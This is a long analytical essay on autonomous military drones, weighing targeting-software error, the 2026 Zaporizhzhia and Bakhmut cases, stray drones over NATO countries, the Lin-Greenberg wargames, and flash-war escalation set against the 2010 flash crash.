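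Better guidance could prevent some accidents. At a 15% success rate, an army needs almost seven drones on average for each hit, and nearly six of them miss. At 75%, one drone misses for every three that hit. If the CSIS figures are roughly right, far fewer explosives should land in unplanned places for each target hit. But "success" here means a hit within a "reasonable radius", and nobody has published how many of the failures were harmless crashes and how many hit people or buildings.

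An operator who loses contact with a drone may be unable to call off its attack. The Fourth Law's module guides a drone over the last 400 to 500 metres, which takes at most 18 seconds at 100 kilometres an hour. Another Ukrainian system, ZIR, can work without its operator for up to three kilometres, or nearly two minutes at that speed. A drone sent 100 miles without a link would be out of reach for more than an hour and a half at the same speed. In that time, soldiers may leave a building and refugees may move in, and the operator could not stop the attack even after learning of the change.

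### Holding a target and choosing one

With last-mile autonomy, the pilot marks a target, and the software tracks that patch of the image from frame to frame and steers the drone towards it. If the pilot has mistaken an ambulance for an army lorry, the software will follow the ambulance.

A drone's lock on its target can also fail. Footage published in January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet-3 drone lock on to an armoured vehicle, then turn aside at the last moment and hit a pile of debris, according to the Institute for the Study of War. The miss did no harm, but the same fault in a busy street could kill people whom neither the pilot nor the software had selected.

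Software that chooses the target starts with a category, such as tanks or fuel containers. It compares camera images with what it learned in training and attacks an object that matches closely enough. Nobody looks at that object before the attack. The software may examine hundreds of objects on one flight, so it has more chances to make a mistake than a drone locked onto a single target. Russia was reportedly testing such drones by May 2025. A Ukrainian electronic warfare expert described groups of two to six that selected their own targets without an operator's approval and had wings of different colours so that they could recognise one another. Russia was launching 30 to 50 of them a day.

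The two kinds of drone can have the same airframe, camera and computer, so after an accident investigators may need the software to find out whether a person chose the target. They may be unable to read it if the computer has burned or the owner has encrypted the software. CSIS reports that Ukrainian companies encrypt their AI software to stop Russia from copying it.

### Why a confident classifier can be wrong

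Engineers train an image classifier by showing it many labelled pictures and adjusting its internal numbers until it usually gives the right label. The classifier learns whatever patterns separate the labels in those pictures. If most of the tanks in the pictures stood in mud and most of the tractors in green fields, the background may affect the result. Ukrainian companies often train small models on small datasets. These models run on cheap chips and are quick to update, but a small dataset is likely to leave out more of what the drone will encounter. Decoys, camouflage, smoke and city streets all make recognition harder.

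A high confidence score offers less protection than it seems to. Many classifiers give each category a raw score, z, and convert the scores into percentages that add up to 100. The percentage for category i is:

p(i) = e^z(i) ÷ (the sum of e^z over all categories)

Suppose software trained only on tanks, lorries and cars gives a combine harvester raw scores of 4 for tank, 1 for lorry and 0 for car. The formula converts these scores to about 94% for tank. That figure means only that the harvester matches the software's learned pattern for tanks much better than its patterns for lorries or cars. Developers can add a "none of these" category, but the software must learn that from examples too, and the examples can't cover everything that is not a target.

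Developers can also check whether the scores are accurate, meaning that about 90% of the objects given a 90% score for "tank" really are tanks. Scores that are accurate in one place may not be accurate in another, because their accuracy, like the share of false alarms, depends on how common real targets are. Suppose a 90% score for "military" is right nine times in ten when developers test the software on equal numbers of military and civilian lorries. On a road with 20 civilian lorries for every military one, the same score will be right only about 31% of the time, even if the lorries look just like those in the test. Requiring a higher score before an attack would help, but the software can still give an unfamiliar object a score of 99%.

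Self-driving cars give some idea of how such software fails outside the laboratory, because American companies must report their crashes. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI* (Cummings, 2026) sorts California crashes from 2023 into four groups. Half involved possible false detections, in which a car braked for an obstacle that wasn't there and the vehicle behind ran into it. Another 33% followed unexpected actions by other people, 10% involved missed objects, and 7% resulted from bad plans.

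The 50% figure is probably too high. Cummings inferred false detections from rear-end collisions, but these also make up about 30% of human drivers' crashes, so some of the self-driving cars may have braked for good reason. The percentages also don't measure how often the cars crash per mile. The more useful finding for weapons designers is that developers had anticipated only the two smaller groups. They discovered the others once the cars were on real streets, which is why Cummings wants armies to build physical test ranges rather than rely on simulation alone.

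One of those crashes also shows that correct detection may not be enough to prevent harm. In late 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise self-driving car. The Cruise car's software had predicted a collision at least seven seconds earlier, yet the car sped up. It braked when it detected her in front of it, but hit her anyway. She then fell underneath, where the car had no sensors, and it dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. A drone could likewise identify a military lorry correctly and still attack after a bus has stopped beside the lorry.

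The comparison with cars in some ways understates the risk from drones. After a false detection, a car usually brakes, while an armed drone may attack. Self-driving car companies also employ remote operators to help cars that get stuck, but a jammed drone can't get help from its operator. Self-driving cars in San Francisco did not face fake pedestrians built to fool their cameras, whereas both armies in Ukraine use inflatable tanks as decoys.

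### Zaporizhzhia, July 6, 2026

The Zaporizhzhia attack killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The Russian operators probably chose the petrol station deliberately. *Russia Launches 151 Drones, Bombs Ukraine Overnight, Kills 3* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reported that Russian forces had struck petrol stations in the Dnipropetrovsk and Zaporizhzhia regions less than a week earlier. Local officials also said that fuel pumps and propane tanks were among the targets of Russia's autonomous drones in the area, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*.

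Only the point of impact, the wall of a block of flats, appears to have been unintended. A direct hit on the propane tanks might have killed more people. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the operators selected a category of target rather than a victim. That is true of the software's task, but the operators had also chosen a place where civilians were likely to be.

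Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator, and that none of them was transmitting. Ukrainian investigators inferred from this that the drones were autonomous. The missing antennas and lack of transmissions are good evidence that nobody was steering the drones, but they don't establish who chose the target. A drone without an antenna could be flying a preset route to fixed coordinates.

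Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers in Russian Molniya drones. Nvidia, the American chip company, sells the module to students and robotics developers for $249 and up, according to Hindustan Times. The module is powerful enough to recognise objects, but a drone could use it only to navigate.

The strongest evidence was the software, which specialists could read because the computer was not encrypted. They found terrain images for navigation and code that, by their account, specified which objects the drone was to recognise and attack. That code is the only published evidence that clearly distinguishes a drone that chooses its target from one that flies to a point on a map.

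It is less clear which drone the files came from. Ukrainian officials told the Times that they had read the computer of the drone that struck the city, but the newspaper's photographs show modules from two other drones that had failed to explode. Meduza's account suggests that those two took part in the same attack, while Rzeczpospolita reports that they were used in earlier ones. Nvidia confirmed that the photographed hardware was its product, but this is not evidence about the code. Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher, called the attack the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system, though Rzeczpospolita reports that she made this conditional on the findings holding up.

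Outsiders can't establish what the drone did in its last seconds without a flight log or video, because even a complete copy of the code would show only what it was capable of doing. The Insider reports that it failed to get round a building near the petrol station. If so, the software may have recognised the tanks correctly and then planned a bad path, or failed to detect the wall. Wind, damage or a navigation error could have had the same result. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, thought the system had been trained in virtual reality. A simulation with too few obstacles could explain the failure, but no public evidence confirms this.

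With a working control link, a pilot might have noticed the wall and turned the drone away. That would not necessarily have saved anyone, because a pilot willing to blow up a petrol station in a city might have steered back towards the tanks.

### The test near Bakhmut

Ukraine had apparently used such weapons two years earlier. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, founder of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told New Scientist in 2026 about a test near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine. According to Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres towards the front in about ten minutes, then switched to what he called Terminator mode and searched a set area for anything to attack. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying, "There is no connection to the drone at all." The crew had no video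 and could not recall the drones.

Piloted drones inspected the area afterwards. Glavcom reports that they found several dead soldiers and a destroyed lorry, while Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) puts the number of dead at two. Two months later, the journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still treated the case as unconfirmed. Former defence minister Fedorov has said that Ukrainian quadcopters killed soldiers autonomously in 2024, which gives the story some support, though he may have meant the same test. Fedorov and Kokhanovskyy are both Ukrainian, and Kokhanovskyy's company makes drones.

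If the account is accurate, it is evidence that the drones could find and kill people, but very weak evidence that they could tell whom to spare. The inspection could show bodies and wrecks, but not whether a soldier had been trying to surrender when a drone attacked, or whether the software would have ignored a civilian, since there may have been none there. Almost anyone in a small area behind Russian lines was likely to be a soldier, so the choice of area explains much of what people might credit to the software, and even very poor recognition could have avoided civilian deaths.

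Kokhanovskyy said the technology was not widely used because the defence ministry bars full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. He added that officials and companies were discussing whether to relax the rule.

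## How governments respond when a military drone strays across a border

A long-range drone that goes off course over western Russia or Ukraine can reach a NATO country within minutes. Officials there usually have to decide whether to shoot it down before they know whose it is, whether it carries explosives, or whether it crossed the border by mistake or on purpose.

On June 8, 2026, a French fighter shot down a drone about 30 kilometres inside Latvia, as Sytas and Laizans reported in *French jet on NATO mission shoots down drone in Latvian airspace* (2026). At 180 kilometres an hour, a drone covers that distance in ten minutes. The Latvian army did not say who had launched it. The drone had come from Russia, but it could have been Ukrainian, because Ukrainian drones on their way to Russian targets also stray into Latvia.

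### What each mistake costs

An armed drone that officials leave alone may hit a town or a power station, but if they shoot at it, the missile or the wreckage may hurt someone. When a NATO jet shot down a drone over Estonia in May 2026, the wreck landed about 30 metres from the nearest home, according to Libertatea's *Răsturnare de situație în cazul dronei doborâte de pilotul român în Estonia*.

If the harm would be about as severe either way, firing makes sense only when it is less likely than waiting to hurt someone. Both likelihoods change as the drone flies on, so pilots who hold their fire over a city may get a safer shot over open country, or may never get another one. Poland's defence minister said in July 2026 that its forces would intercept drones and missiles that could threaten populated areas, according to Antena 3's *ISW*, which implies that they would let some of the others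 fall.

Public warnings involve a similar trade-off. Residents near the Latvian town of Rēzekne complained in May that phone alerts had started an hour after a drone crashed, according to Ada Derana's *Latvian PM resigns after row over stray Ukrainian drones* (2026). Too much caution causes problems as well. One night in November, reports of weather balloons led Lithuanian officials to restrict airport landings, and about 470 passengers had to change their plans.

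Mistakes about intent could do far more harm. A government that mistakes an accident for an attack may retaliate for something nobody ordered, possibly against the wrong country. If it treats a real attack as accidental, the attacker may try again with more drones.

### Incursions along NATO's eastern edge

Around 20 Russian drones crossed into Poland in one night in September 2025. Allied jets shot down drones over the country for the first time, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks*, and Poland asked its allies for formal consultations.

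Many of the drones that strayed into the Baltic states in 2026 were probably Ukrainian. One hit the chimney of Estonia's Auvere power plant on March 25. Three entered Latvia on May 7. One crashed, another flew out again, and the third struck an oil depot near Rēzekne. It damaged four empty tanks, according to HotNews.ro's *Dronele căzute în Letonia provoacă demisia prim-ministrei Evika Silina și prăbușirea guvernului*.

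On May 19, NATO forces intercepted a drone over a Baltic state for the first time since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 (AFP, *NATO Jet Shoots Down Stray Ukrainian Drone In Estonia*, 2026). Latvian forces detected the drone and warned Estonia, whose own radar then picked it up. A Romanian F-16 based in Lithuania shot it down over Estonia (Pala and Bir, *NATO confirms Romanian fighter jet shot down drone over Estonian airspace*, 2026). Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, said officials based the decision on the drone's course and that the drone was most probably meant for targets in Russia (Los Angeles Times, *A NATO fighter jet shoots down a Ukrainian drone over Estonia*, 2026).

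Before a drone was shot down over Latvia on June 8, officials told residents to take shelter, and NATO command made the final decision to fire. Nobody was hurt. NATO jets destroyed another drone over Latvia in August, according to Bloomberg's *Nato jets shoot down drone that entered Lithuanian airspace from Belarus* (2026).

Most of the drones that have strayed into Romania have been Russian. Drones and debris have landed there since 2023 during attacks on Ukraine's Danube ports and the Odesa region, and Romania responded more forcefully from July 2026. An F-16 shot down a drone on July 24, according to Euronews' *Romania says F-16 shot down drone over the country's airspace* (2026). Two days later, after the third incursion in three days, Romanian pilots shot down another over the Black Sea, according to Mcneil and Ghirda's *Romania scrambles F-16 jets and downs a suspected Russian drone*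 (2026). After another shootdown on August 16, a NATO spokesman said only that the drone "appears to be Russian", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Suspected Russian drone shot down in NATO airspace in Romania*.

On September 15, Italian jets shot down a drone over Lithuania, the first ever shot down there. It had probably come from Belarus and flown for about 30 minutes along the edges of populated areas, according to The Korea Times' *NATO jets down drone over Lithuania* (2026). It was five kilometres from a hydroelectric plant when the jets hit it, and soldiers later found explosives at the crash site. The defence minister, Robertas Kaunas, said tracing the flight path would show whether the drone was Russian, and so perhaps a provocation, or another country's defensive drone.

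Fog and cloud kept pilots from identifying a drone over Lithuania on October 18, so nobody gave an order to fire, according to the Russian tabloid Life.ru, which cited Kaunas. Weather may again have been a problem on November 11. Four drones and dozens of suspected balloons approached from Belarus that night, according to Euronews' *‘A restless and difficult night’ in the Baltics* (2026). One drone flew into Lithuania, crossed briefly into Poland, returned to Lithuania and went on to Latvia. Pilots found it near the city of Kaunas but held their fire because it was over an urban area. They later tried twice to destroy it and failed, according to Daily Baltic's *NATO jets fail twice to shoot down drone over Lithuania* (2026). Fragments of a missile that had missed turned up in the Biržai district.

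On November 24, Polish officials accused Russia of deliberately sending a reconnaissance drone across the border, according to UA.News' *Latvia Sent Drones into the Sky Due to an Unknown Drone*. Two days later, Romania scrambled jets in response to drones that did not arrive. On November 27, an unidentified drone briefly entered Latvia, according to Reuters' *Drone briefly violates Latvian airspace, Latvian armed forces say* (2026). The Latvian military sent up an interceptor drone, which returned without revealing where the other drone had come from, according to Cole's *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets* (2026). An alert sounded across six Estonian counties the same morning, while Russian forces were fighting off a Ukrainian attack on the neighbouring Leningrad region.

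In some cases, officials had no decision to make because they learned of the drone only from its wreckage. A Romanian found one with explosives in a field on September 1. Estonian authorities found the remains of another near Aakre on August 24 and still don't know when it entered the country. Estonian radars detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently, and keeping the country's own anti-drone weapons ready around the clock all year would take more than 1,000 people, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026).

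### Why Ukrainian drones fly into friendly countries

Ukraine attacks Russian ports on the Baltic Sea, including Ust-Luga, which is close to Estonia. Some of its drones have strayed into Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, all NATO members. Ukrainian officials apologise for these incidents and blame Russian jamming and spoofing. Russian officials accuse Ukraine of using NATO airspace as cover. The four governments say they never gave Ukraine permission to use their airspace and, according to Hindustan Times, generally hold Russia responsible because it started the war.

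Estonia has published the most useful numbers. Martin Herem, who was defence minister by December, counted 39 Ukrainian drones that had entered Estonia on 12 days, including six that fell there. In the same period, thousands had attacked targets in nearby parts of Russia. Even if "thousands" means only 2,000, under 2% strayed into Estonia. Most of those stayed only minutes. This pattern fits occasional error better than regular use of Estonian airspace as a shortcut, though it doesn't rule out a few deliberate crossings. Herem also said the recovered parts did not contradict Ukraine's account, but investigators had only the parts that survived.

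The 39 entries fell on so few days that they may have had shared causes, such as heavy jamming on particular nights, but ordinary errors would also cluster during large raids. Herem listed mistakes in setting routes, technical faults, and electronic or physical interference by Russian air defences. He had no confirmed explanation for a drone that reached Estonia on November 11 after flying over Lithuania and Latvia. Ukraine's preferred explanation, which is also the least embarrassing for Ukraine, is therefore plausible but probably incomplete.

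After the Rēzekne incident, Ukrainian Foreign Minister Andrii Sybiha said that Russia had deliberately used electronic warfare to divert the drones from their targets. *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (Höller, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian official also said Russia was using spoofing to send drones into the Baltic states. If Russia steered the drones deliberately, the crash in Latvia would be an attack, not an accident. The wreckage could look the same in either case, and nobody has published evidence that settles the question.

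On May 19 Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service claimed that Ukraine was preparing to launch drones from the Baltic states and had already sent personnel to Latvia. It offered no evidence and warned that NATO membership would not protect Latvia from "just retribution". Latvia's president called the claim a lie. Baltic officials did, however, complain about Ukraine's drone routes. Pevkur said Estonia had repeatedly told the Ukrainians to keep them as far from NATO territory as possible.

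### The fall of Latvia's government

The drones that entered Latvia on May 7 injured nobody, but the government collapsed within a week. Prime Minister Evika Siliņa dismissed the defence minister, Andris Sprūds, saying he had not deployed anti-drone equipment fast enough. His party, the Progressives, withdrew from the coalition, and Siliņa resigned on May 14, according to The Irish Times' *Latvian government collapses over Russia-bound Ukrainian drones* (2026).

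The drones were the trigger, but the coalition was fragile for other reasons too. An election was due in October, and Siliņa said she had asked Sprūds to resign partly because of the state of the defence sector as a whole. Latvia was spending about 5% of its national income on defence, so voters could reasonably ask why it had neither stopped the drones nor warned people in time.

The episode gave later ministers a strong reason to shoot drones down. When the French jet shot one down in June, the new prime minister, Andris Kulbergs, praised the "swift decision-making". The earlier episode also gave Russia a possible motive for diverting drones on purpose, whether or not it had done so before. Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, said that Russia wanted to divide the West and get its neighbours to tell Ukraine to stop its attacks.

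### Accident or provocation in Poland

The dispute over intent was sharpest after November 20, 2026, when three Russian weapons came down in south-eastern Poland during a mass attack on Ukraine. Polish commanders had tracked up to 11 missiles and drones that might cross the border. They sent up Polish, Swedish and Dutch aircraft but did not fire, because the situation did not meet the conditions in Poland's rules of engagement. The three weapons caused no casualties or serious damage.

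Officials first described two missiles and a jet-powered drone. Two days later, prosecutors said all three were Kh-101 cruise missiles built near Moscow that same quarter, according to the Greek news site Enikos. An armed Kh-101 had also exploded in Poland four months earlier, according to YAC News' *Russian missiles hit Poland again, Tusk rejects any accident* (2026).

Polish Prime Minister Donald Tusk called the incursion an intentional provocation, while US President Donald Trump said the weapons had landed in Poland by accident, according to UA.News' *Russian Missiles in Poland*. The Institute for the Study of War agreed with Tusk, pointing out that one missile fell about 35 kilometres from Nowa Dęba, where troops from several European countries were rehearsing a deployment to Ukraine. Ministers and military chiefs were visiting the exercise that day.

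How much this coincidence should persuade anyone depends on what they believed beforehand. If an accident was equally likely on any of the exercise's 14 days, it had a one in 14 chance of falling on the day of the visit, whereas a planned provocation would almost certainly have fallen then. The timing therefore multiplies the odds of a deliberate act rather than an accident by up to 14. Someone who had put the chance of a deliberate act at 1% should raise it to about 12%, while 10% would become about 61% and 50% about 93%. The factor of 14 overstates the evidence, because analysts would also have seen significance in an incident on another date, such as that of a summit or an anniversary.

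Two officials can agree on every fact about a drone's border crossing and still disagree about whether it was an accident. Estonian ministers believe Ukraine's explanation partly because they trust Ukraine, and a Russian apology for the same event would persuade far fewer people. Pakistan had to decide whether to believe India in 2022, when India said it had fired a missile into Pakistan by accident. Iranian leaders treated the shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655 as deliberate despite American assurances, according to an essay on The Forge, an Australian defence website.

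### Why the incursions have not led to war

By early December 2026, none of these incidents had led to fighting between NATO and Russia. One reason is that governments could shoot down a drone before identifying it with little danger. The jets fired over allied territory or nearby waters at aircraft with nobody on board, so if pilots were wrong about the owner, that owner lost only a machine. Retaliation would have required stronger evidence of who owned the drone, and governments gave themselves days to look for it. Perrow found that tightly coupled systems lack this kind of slack.

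Many of the drones also belonged to Ukraine, a friendly country. A Ukrainian drone over Estonia gives NATO no obvious reason to attack Russia, even if Russian jamming sent it there. When governments suspected Russia or Belarus, they summoned ambassadors, consulted allies and strengthened air defences. Russia tied its threat in May to launches from Baltic soil, which left it the option of not acting.

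Private contact helped in at least one case. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, phoned Pevkur to apologise on the day of the Estonian shootdown, and experts from both countries were already working on prevention. It is less clear what NATO and Russian officers told each other, although hotlines exist for such calls.

Luck also played a part, since the tanks near Rēzekne were empty and the missiles in Poland landed in fields or near a railway depot. Estonia's six fallen drones are weak evidence of safety, because even if a third of such falls killed somebody, six in a row would cause no deaths about 9% of the time. But deaths would not necessarily lead to war. In November 2022 a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów, and early reports blamed Russia. Polish and NATO leaders waited, and by the next day they thought it had probably been a stray Ukrainian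 air-defence missile.

### How officers react to losing a drone

Governments may show more restraint when a downed aircraft had nobody on board. Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, tested this in *Wargame of Drones* (2022) with 28 people who had military experience. They formed seven teams of three to five, each playing a US planning cell that advised a senior commander. In the scenario, an American reconnaissance aircraft was flying over Dakastan, a fictional ally, when neighbouring Katunia shot it down with a missile, and the wreckage fell in Katunia. Four randomly chosen teams learned that they had lost an unarmed Predator drone, while the other three learned that they had lost a crewed MC-12 plane and the four people in it. Everything else was the same, and each team had 30 minutes to propose a response.

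None of the four drone teams recommended military strikes, and all three crewed-aircraft teams did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, the chance that those three would be the crewed-aircraft teams would have been one in 35, or about 3%. This is a notable result for such a small study, although Lin-Greenberg does not claim that seven games allow statistical conclusions.

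The discussions help explain the difference. Drone teams joked about their loss, and one agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." They still worried about looking weak, so they proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts or shows of force. In the other games, an Army colonel said, "The gloves are off," and two teams planned to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. Even these teams tried to limit the damage, such as by striking a single missile site.

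The crew died in every crewed version of the games, so the results can't separate the effect of the deaths from the effect of losing a crewed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg therefore surveyed 158 US military officers, some of whom read that the pilot had been rescued or captured. They chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they preferred milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

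Governments have treated drones and crewed aircraft differently in real incidents. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. NATO forces usually tried to shoot down Russian drones in 2025, but they intercepted rather than shot down three Russian fighters that entered Estonian airspace that September, as Dizikes noted in *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (2025).

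The games had no live opponent, so they measured a first response but could not show whether the two sides would keep retaliating. All the surveyed officers were American, and elected leaders might worry more about public anger than officers do. Lin-Greenberg also expects countries to become less patient if repeated losses begin to weaken their forces.

### Lower stakes and more incidents

The same indifference to losing a drone can make leaders bolder. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else, or in this case a machine, would suffer the harm. Lin-Greenberg accepts this point and found in another wargame that players might be more willing to shoot down a rival's drone if they expected little retaliation. *The Remote Revolution* (Lin-Greenberg, 2025) concludes that drones make conflict more frequent but make each operation less likely to escalate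 into a wider conflict.

Replacing crewed aircraft with drones could make each incident less likely to start a war but also make incidents more common, so the overall risk could rise or fall. Suppose ten incidents with crewed aircraft each have a 1% chance of starting a war. The chance of at least one war is about 10%. If drones cut the chance per incident to 0.2% but lead to 100 incidents, the chance of at least one war rises to about 18%. Nobody knows the real figures. Wargames can provide some evidence about the chance per incident, but little about how many incidents there will be.

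Both sides of the argument cite Iran's destruction of an American Global Hawk drone in 2019. Lin-Greenberg sees American restraint in the incident, because the United States answered with a cyberattack and Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been on board. The Forge's essay calls it a dangerous miscalculation by Iran, since Trump ordered a strike and cancelled it less than an hour before it was due. Trump may well have cancelled the strike because the drone had no crew, but its destruction still brought the two countries close to open fighting.

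In the essay's most worrying example, from February 2018, an armed Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israeli airspace. Israel shot it down, then bombed the base that had launched it. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 during that raid, and Israel responded with strikes on Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus. Russian intervention eventually calmed the exchange. The loss of a crewed jet made the conflict worse, as Lin-Greenberg would predict, but Israel had first retaliated after an incident in which nobody had died.

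The wargames tested how officers respond when someone shoots down their drone over a third country. They did not cover how a government responds to a drone over its own territory, which is the position Israel was in when it responded to a hostile drone, and the one a Polish or Estonian government would be in if a stray drone hit a school.

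## How automated forces could escalate by reacting to each other

None of the drones that strayed into NATO countries in 2025 and 2026 started a war, partly because governments could spend days finding out who owned a drone before choosing a response. In a flash war, automated forces would respond to each other too fast for governments to investigate first. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* mentions flash wars among the new risks that some analysts expect from military AI.

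### Two sound systems, one dangerous pair

Suppose two rival navies patrol the same strait. One has air-defence radars that switch on when a drone comes close. The other keeps drones circling above its ships which, like the Israeli Harpy, are designed to dive into enemy radars. A surveillance drone wanders off course, and a radar switches on to follow it. A circling drone dives at the radar. The ship carrying the radar shoots it down and, under its self-defence rules, also fires at the other drones nearby. The second navy's software registers several losses within a minute and sends more drones to attack the launchers. Apart from the drone that wandered, every machine has worked as designed, and both navies would see from their records that they acted in self-defence.

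Neither navy could have ruled this out by testing. Each can run its own software thousands of times, but the other side keeps its software secret and may change it without warning. Engineers therefore test against an imitation of the enemy's software, built from intelligence reports and guesses. If the real software escalates more readily than the imitation, a real encounter may escalate even though the tests did not.

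Even with a stolen copy of the enemy's software, a military could only partly test how the two sides' weapons would react to each other. If each side's weapons had 20 settings for how freely they may fire, there would be 400 pairs of settings to test, and the result of each could still depend on the weather, the distance between the forces and which side moved first.

### The flash crash of 2010

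In a well-documented case from finance, automated systems that worked individually failed when they interacted. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices, already down more than 4%, fell another 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The SEC and CFTC, which regulate American stock and futures markets, investigated for nearly five months. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprinted a summary of their findings, which trace parts of the crash second by second.

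Investors were nervous that day because of the European debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of an E-Mini follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The program was set to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price, and it sold the contracts in about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of at least that size, the company had combined manual trading with programs that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

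High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell extremely quickly, bought many of the first contracts. They rarely hold more than a few thousand at once, so between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them. They traded nearly 140,000 contracts in the same period. The fund's program sold faster when trading was heavier, so it sped up, even though heavy trading no longer meant there were plenty of willing buyers. The price fell by about 3% in four minutes.

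Then the high-frequency traders began passing the same contracts back and forth. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. Orders to buy shrank to less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7% in about 15 seconds.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that the safeguard is meant to stop a chain of orders from pushing the price outside a set band, six index points either way for the E-Mini. During the pause, traders could submit, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed no trades. It then reopened the market with an auction, as it does at the start of each day. By then there was less pressure to sell and more interest in buying, and the price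 soon began to rise. The pause ended the fall even though the fund's program, which had set it off, went on selling until about 2:51, well into the recovery.

Individual shares went through a second crisis at about the same time. Many trading firms' systems paused automatically when prices moved too far. A significant number of firms then withdrew completely, leaving some shares with almost no buyers. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny or less and others at up to $100,000. The exchanges agreed to cancel these trades after the market closed.

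The market-wide circuit breakers, which halt all trading after a very large fall, did not trigger that day. Regulators soon added a trial rule that paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five minutes. CME Group (2010), the owner of the Chicago exchange, urged regulators to require brief pauses like its own in every market.

Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders' programs bought and sold in much the same pattern when prices collapsed as they had on the three days before. With a very large seller in the market, however, the same behaviour had a different result. Analysts still dispute the seller's role. The market data company Nanex argued that the fund never submitted orders that would execute immediately, while a later study by Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were of that kind.

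### What carries over to armed forces

The crash shows that programs with sensible rules can together produce a result none of their owners wanted. It also shows that a signal a program depends on can become unreliable under stress. Heavy trading usually means that a seller can find buyers, but the fund's program relied on that when it was no longer true. Military software might likewise treat a burst of radar activity as a sign of attack when the other side has only switched on its defences.

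Some traders bought cheap E-Minis and sold shares at the same time, which spread the fall in prices from the futures market to the stock market. A shared military network could spread escalation in a similar way if an alarm in one place automatically put forces elsewhere on higher alert.

The market recovered mainly because a single exchange had the authority and the technical means to stop everyone at once, and nobody has that power over two hostile forces. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, which makes the same comparison, argues that without a way to halt escalation on all sides, keeping people in the loop may only delay it. One side could stop by itself, but it could still be attacked. The trading firms' separate pauses are a warning, since they protected each firm but made the market as a whole worse.

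When a sound company's shares fall to a penny in a market crash, traders can profit by buying them, which raises the price. Sinking a ship creates no such incentive to de-escalate, though fear of further losses may have a similar effect. Exchanges can also cancel mistaken trades, and regulators can examine a record of every trade. Deaths in an automated clash could not be reversed, and each government would have only its own record of events and good reasons not to share it.

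### A simple feedback model

A small model shows when this kind of exchange grows and when it dies out. Its numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for real forces. Suppose each side answers the other's last action with one of its own, multiplied by a fixed number called its gain. A side with a gain of 1.2 answers ten shots with 12. If a round consists of one response from each side, an incident of size x grows after n rounds to:

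x × (gain of A × gain of B)^n

Activity grows if the product of the two gains is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

| Gains | Product | Size of the incident after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 1.2 | 1.44 | About 38 times the original |
| 1.2 and 0.8 | 0.96 | About two-thirds of the original |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.64 | About 1% of the original |

The table also shows how both sides could test their systems honestly and still underestimate the risk of escalation. Suppose each side's real gain is 1.2, but each assumes the other's is 0.8. In their simulations the product is 0.96 and incidents slowly fade, so both sides approve their systems. When the two forces meet, the product is 1.44 and incidents escalate.

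A weak response on one side can still feed a spiral if the other side's response is strong enough. The fund's program in 2010 sold only nine contracts for every 100 that the market traded, a gain of 0.09. But if each contract it sold had led everyone else to trade more than about 11, the product of the two gains would have exceeded 1 and the selling would have kept growing. One side can also calm an exchange alone by keeping its own gain low enough. Against an opponent with a gain of 1.2, any gain below about 0.83 keeps the product below 1.

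The length of a round determines whether people have time to intervene, though it doesn't by itself affect whether an incident grows. If a round takes 30 seconds and the gains are 1.2, an incident grows to more than four times its original size in two minutes, when a duty officer might only just have found the right person to call. If a round takes a day, the same growth takes four days, so leaders have time to talk to each other, check what happened and lower the gain by ordering a weaker response.

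Even slow escalation can lead to war if nobody uses the time to stop it. On one reading of 1914, the mobilisation timetables worked like a feedback loop with a gain above 1, in which each response is larger than the one before, even though each round lasted days. A fast exchange between two restrained systems, by contrast, would fade within minutes.

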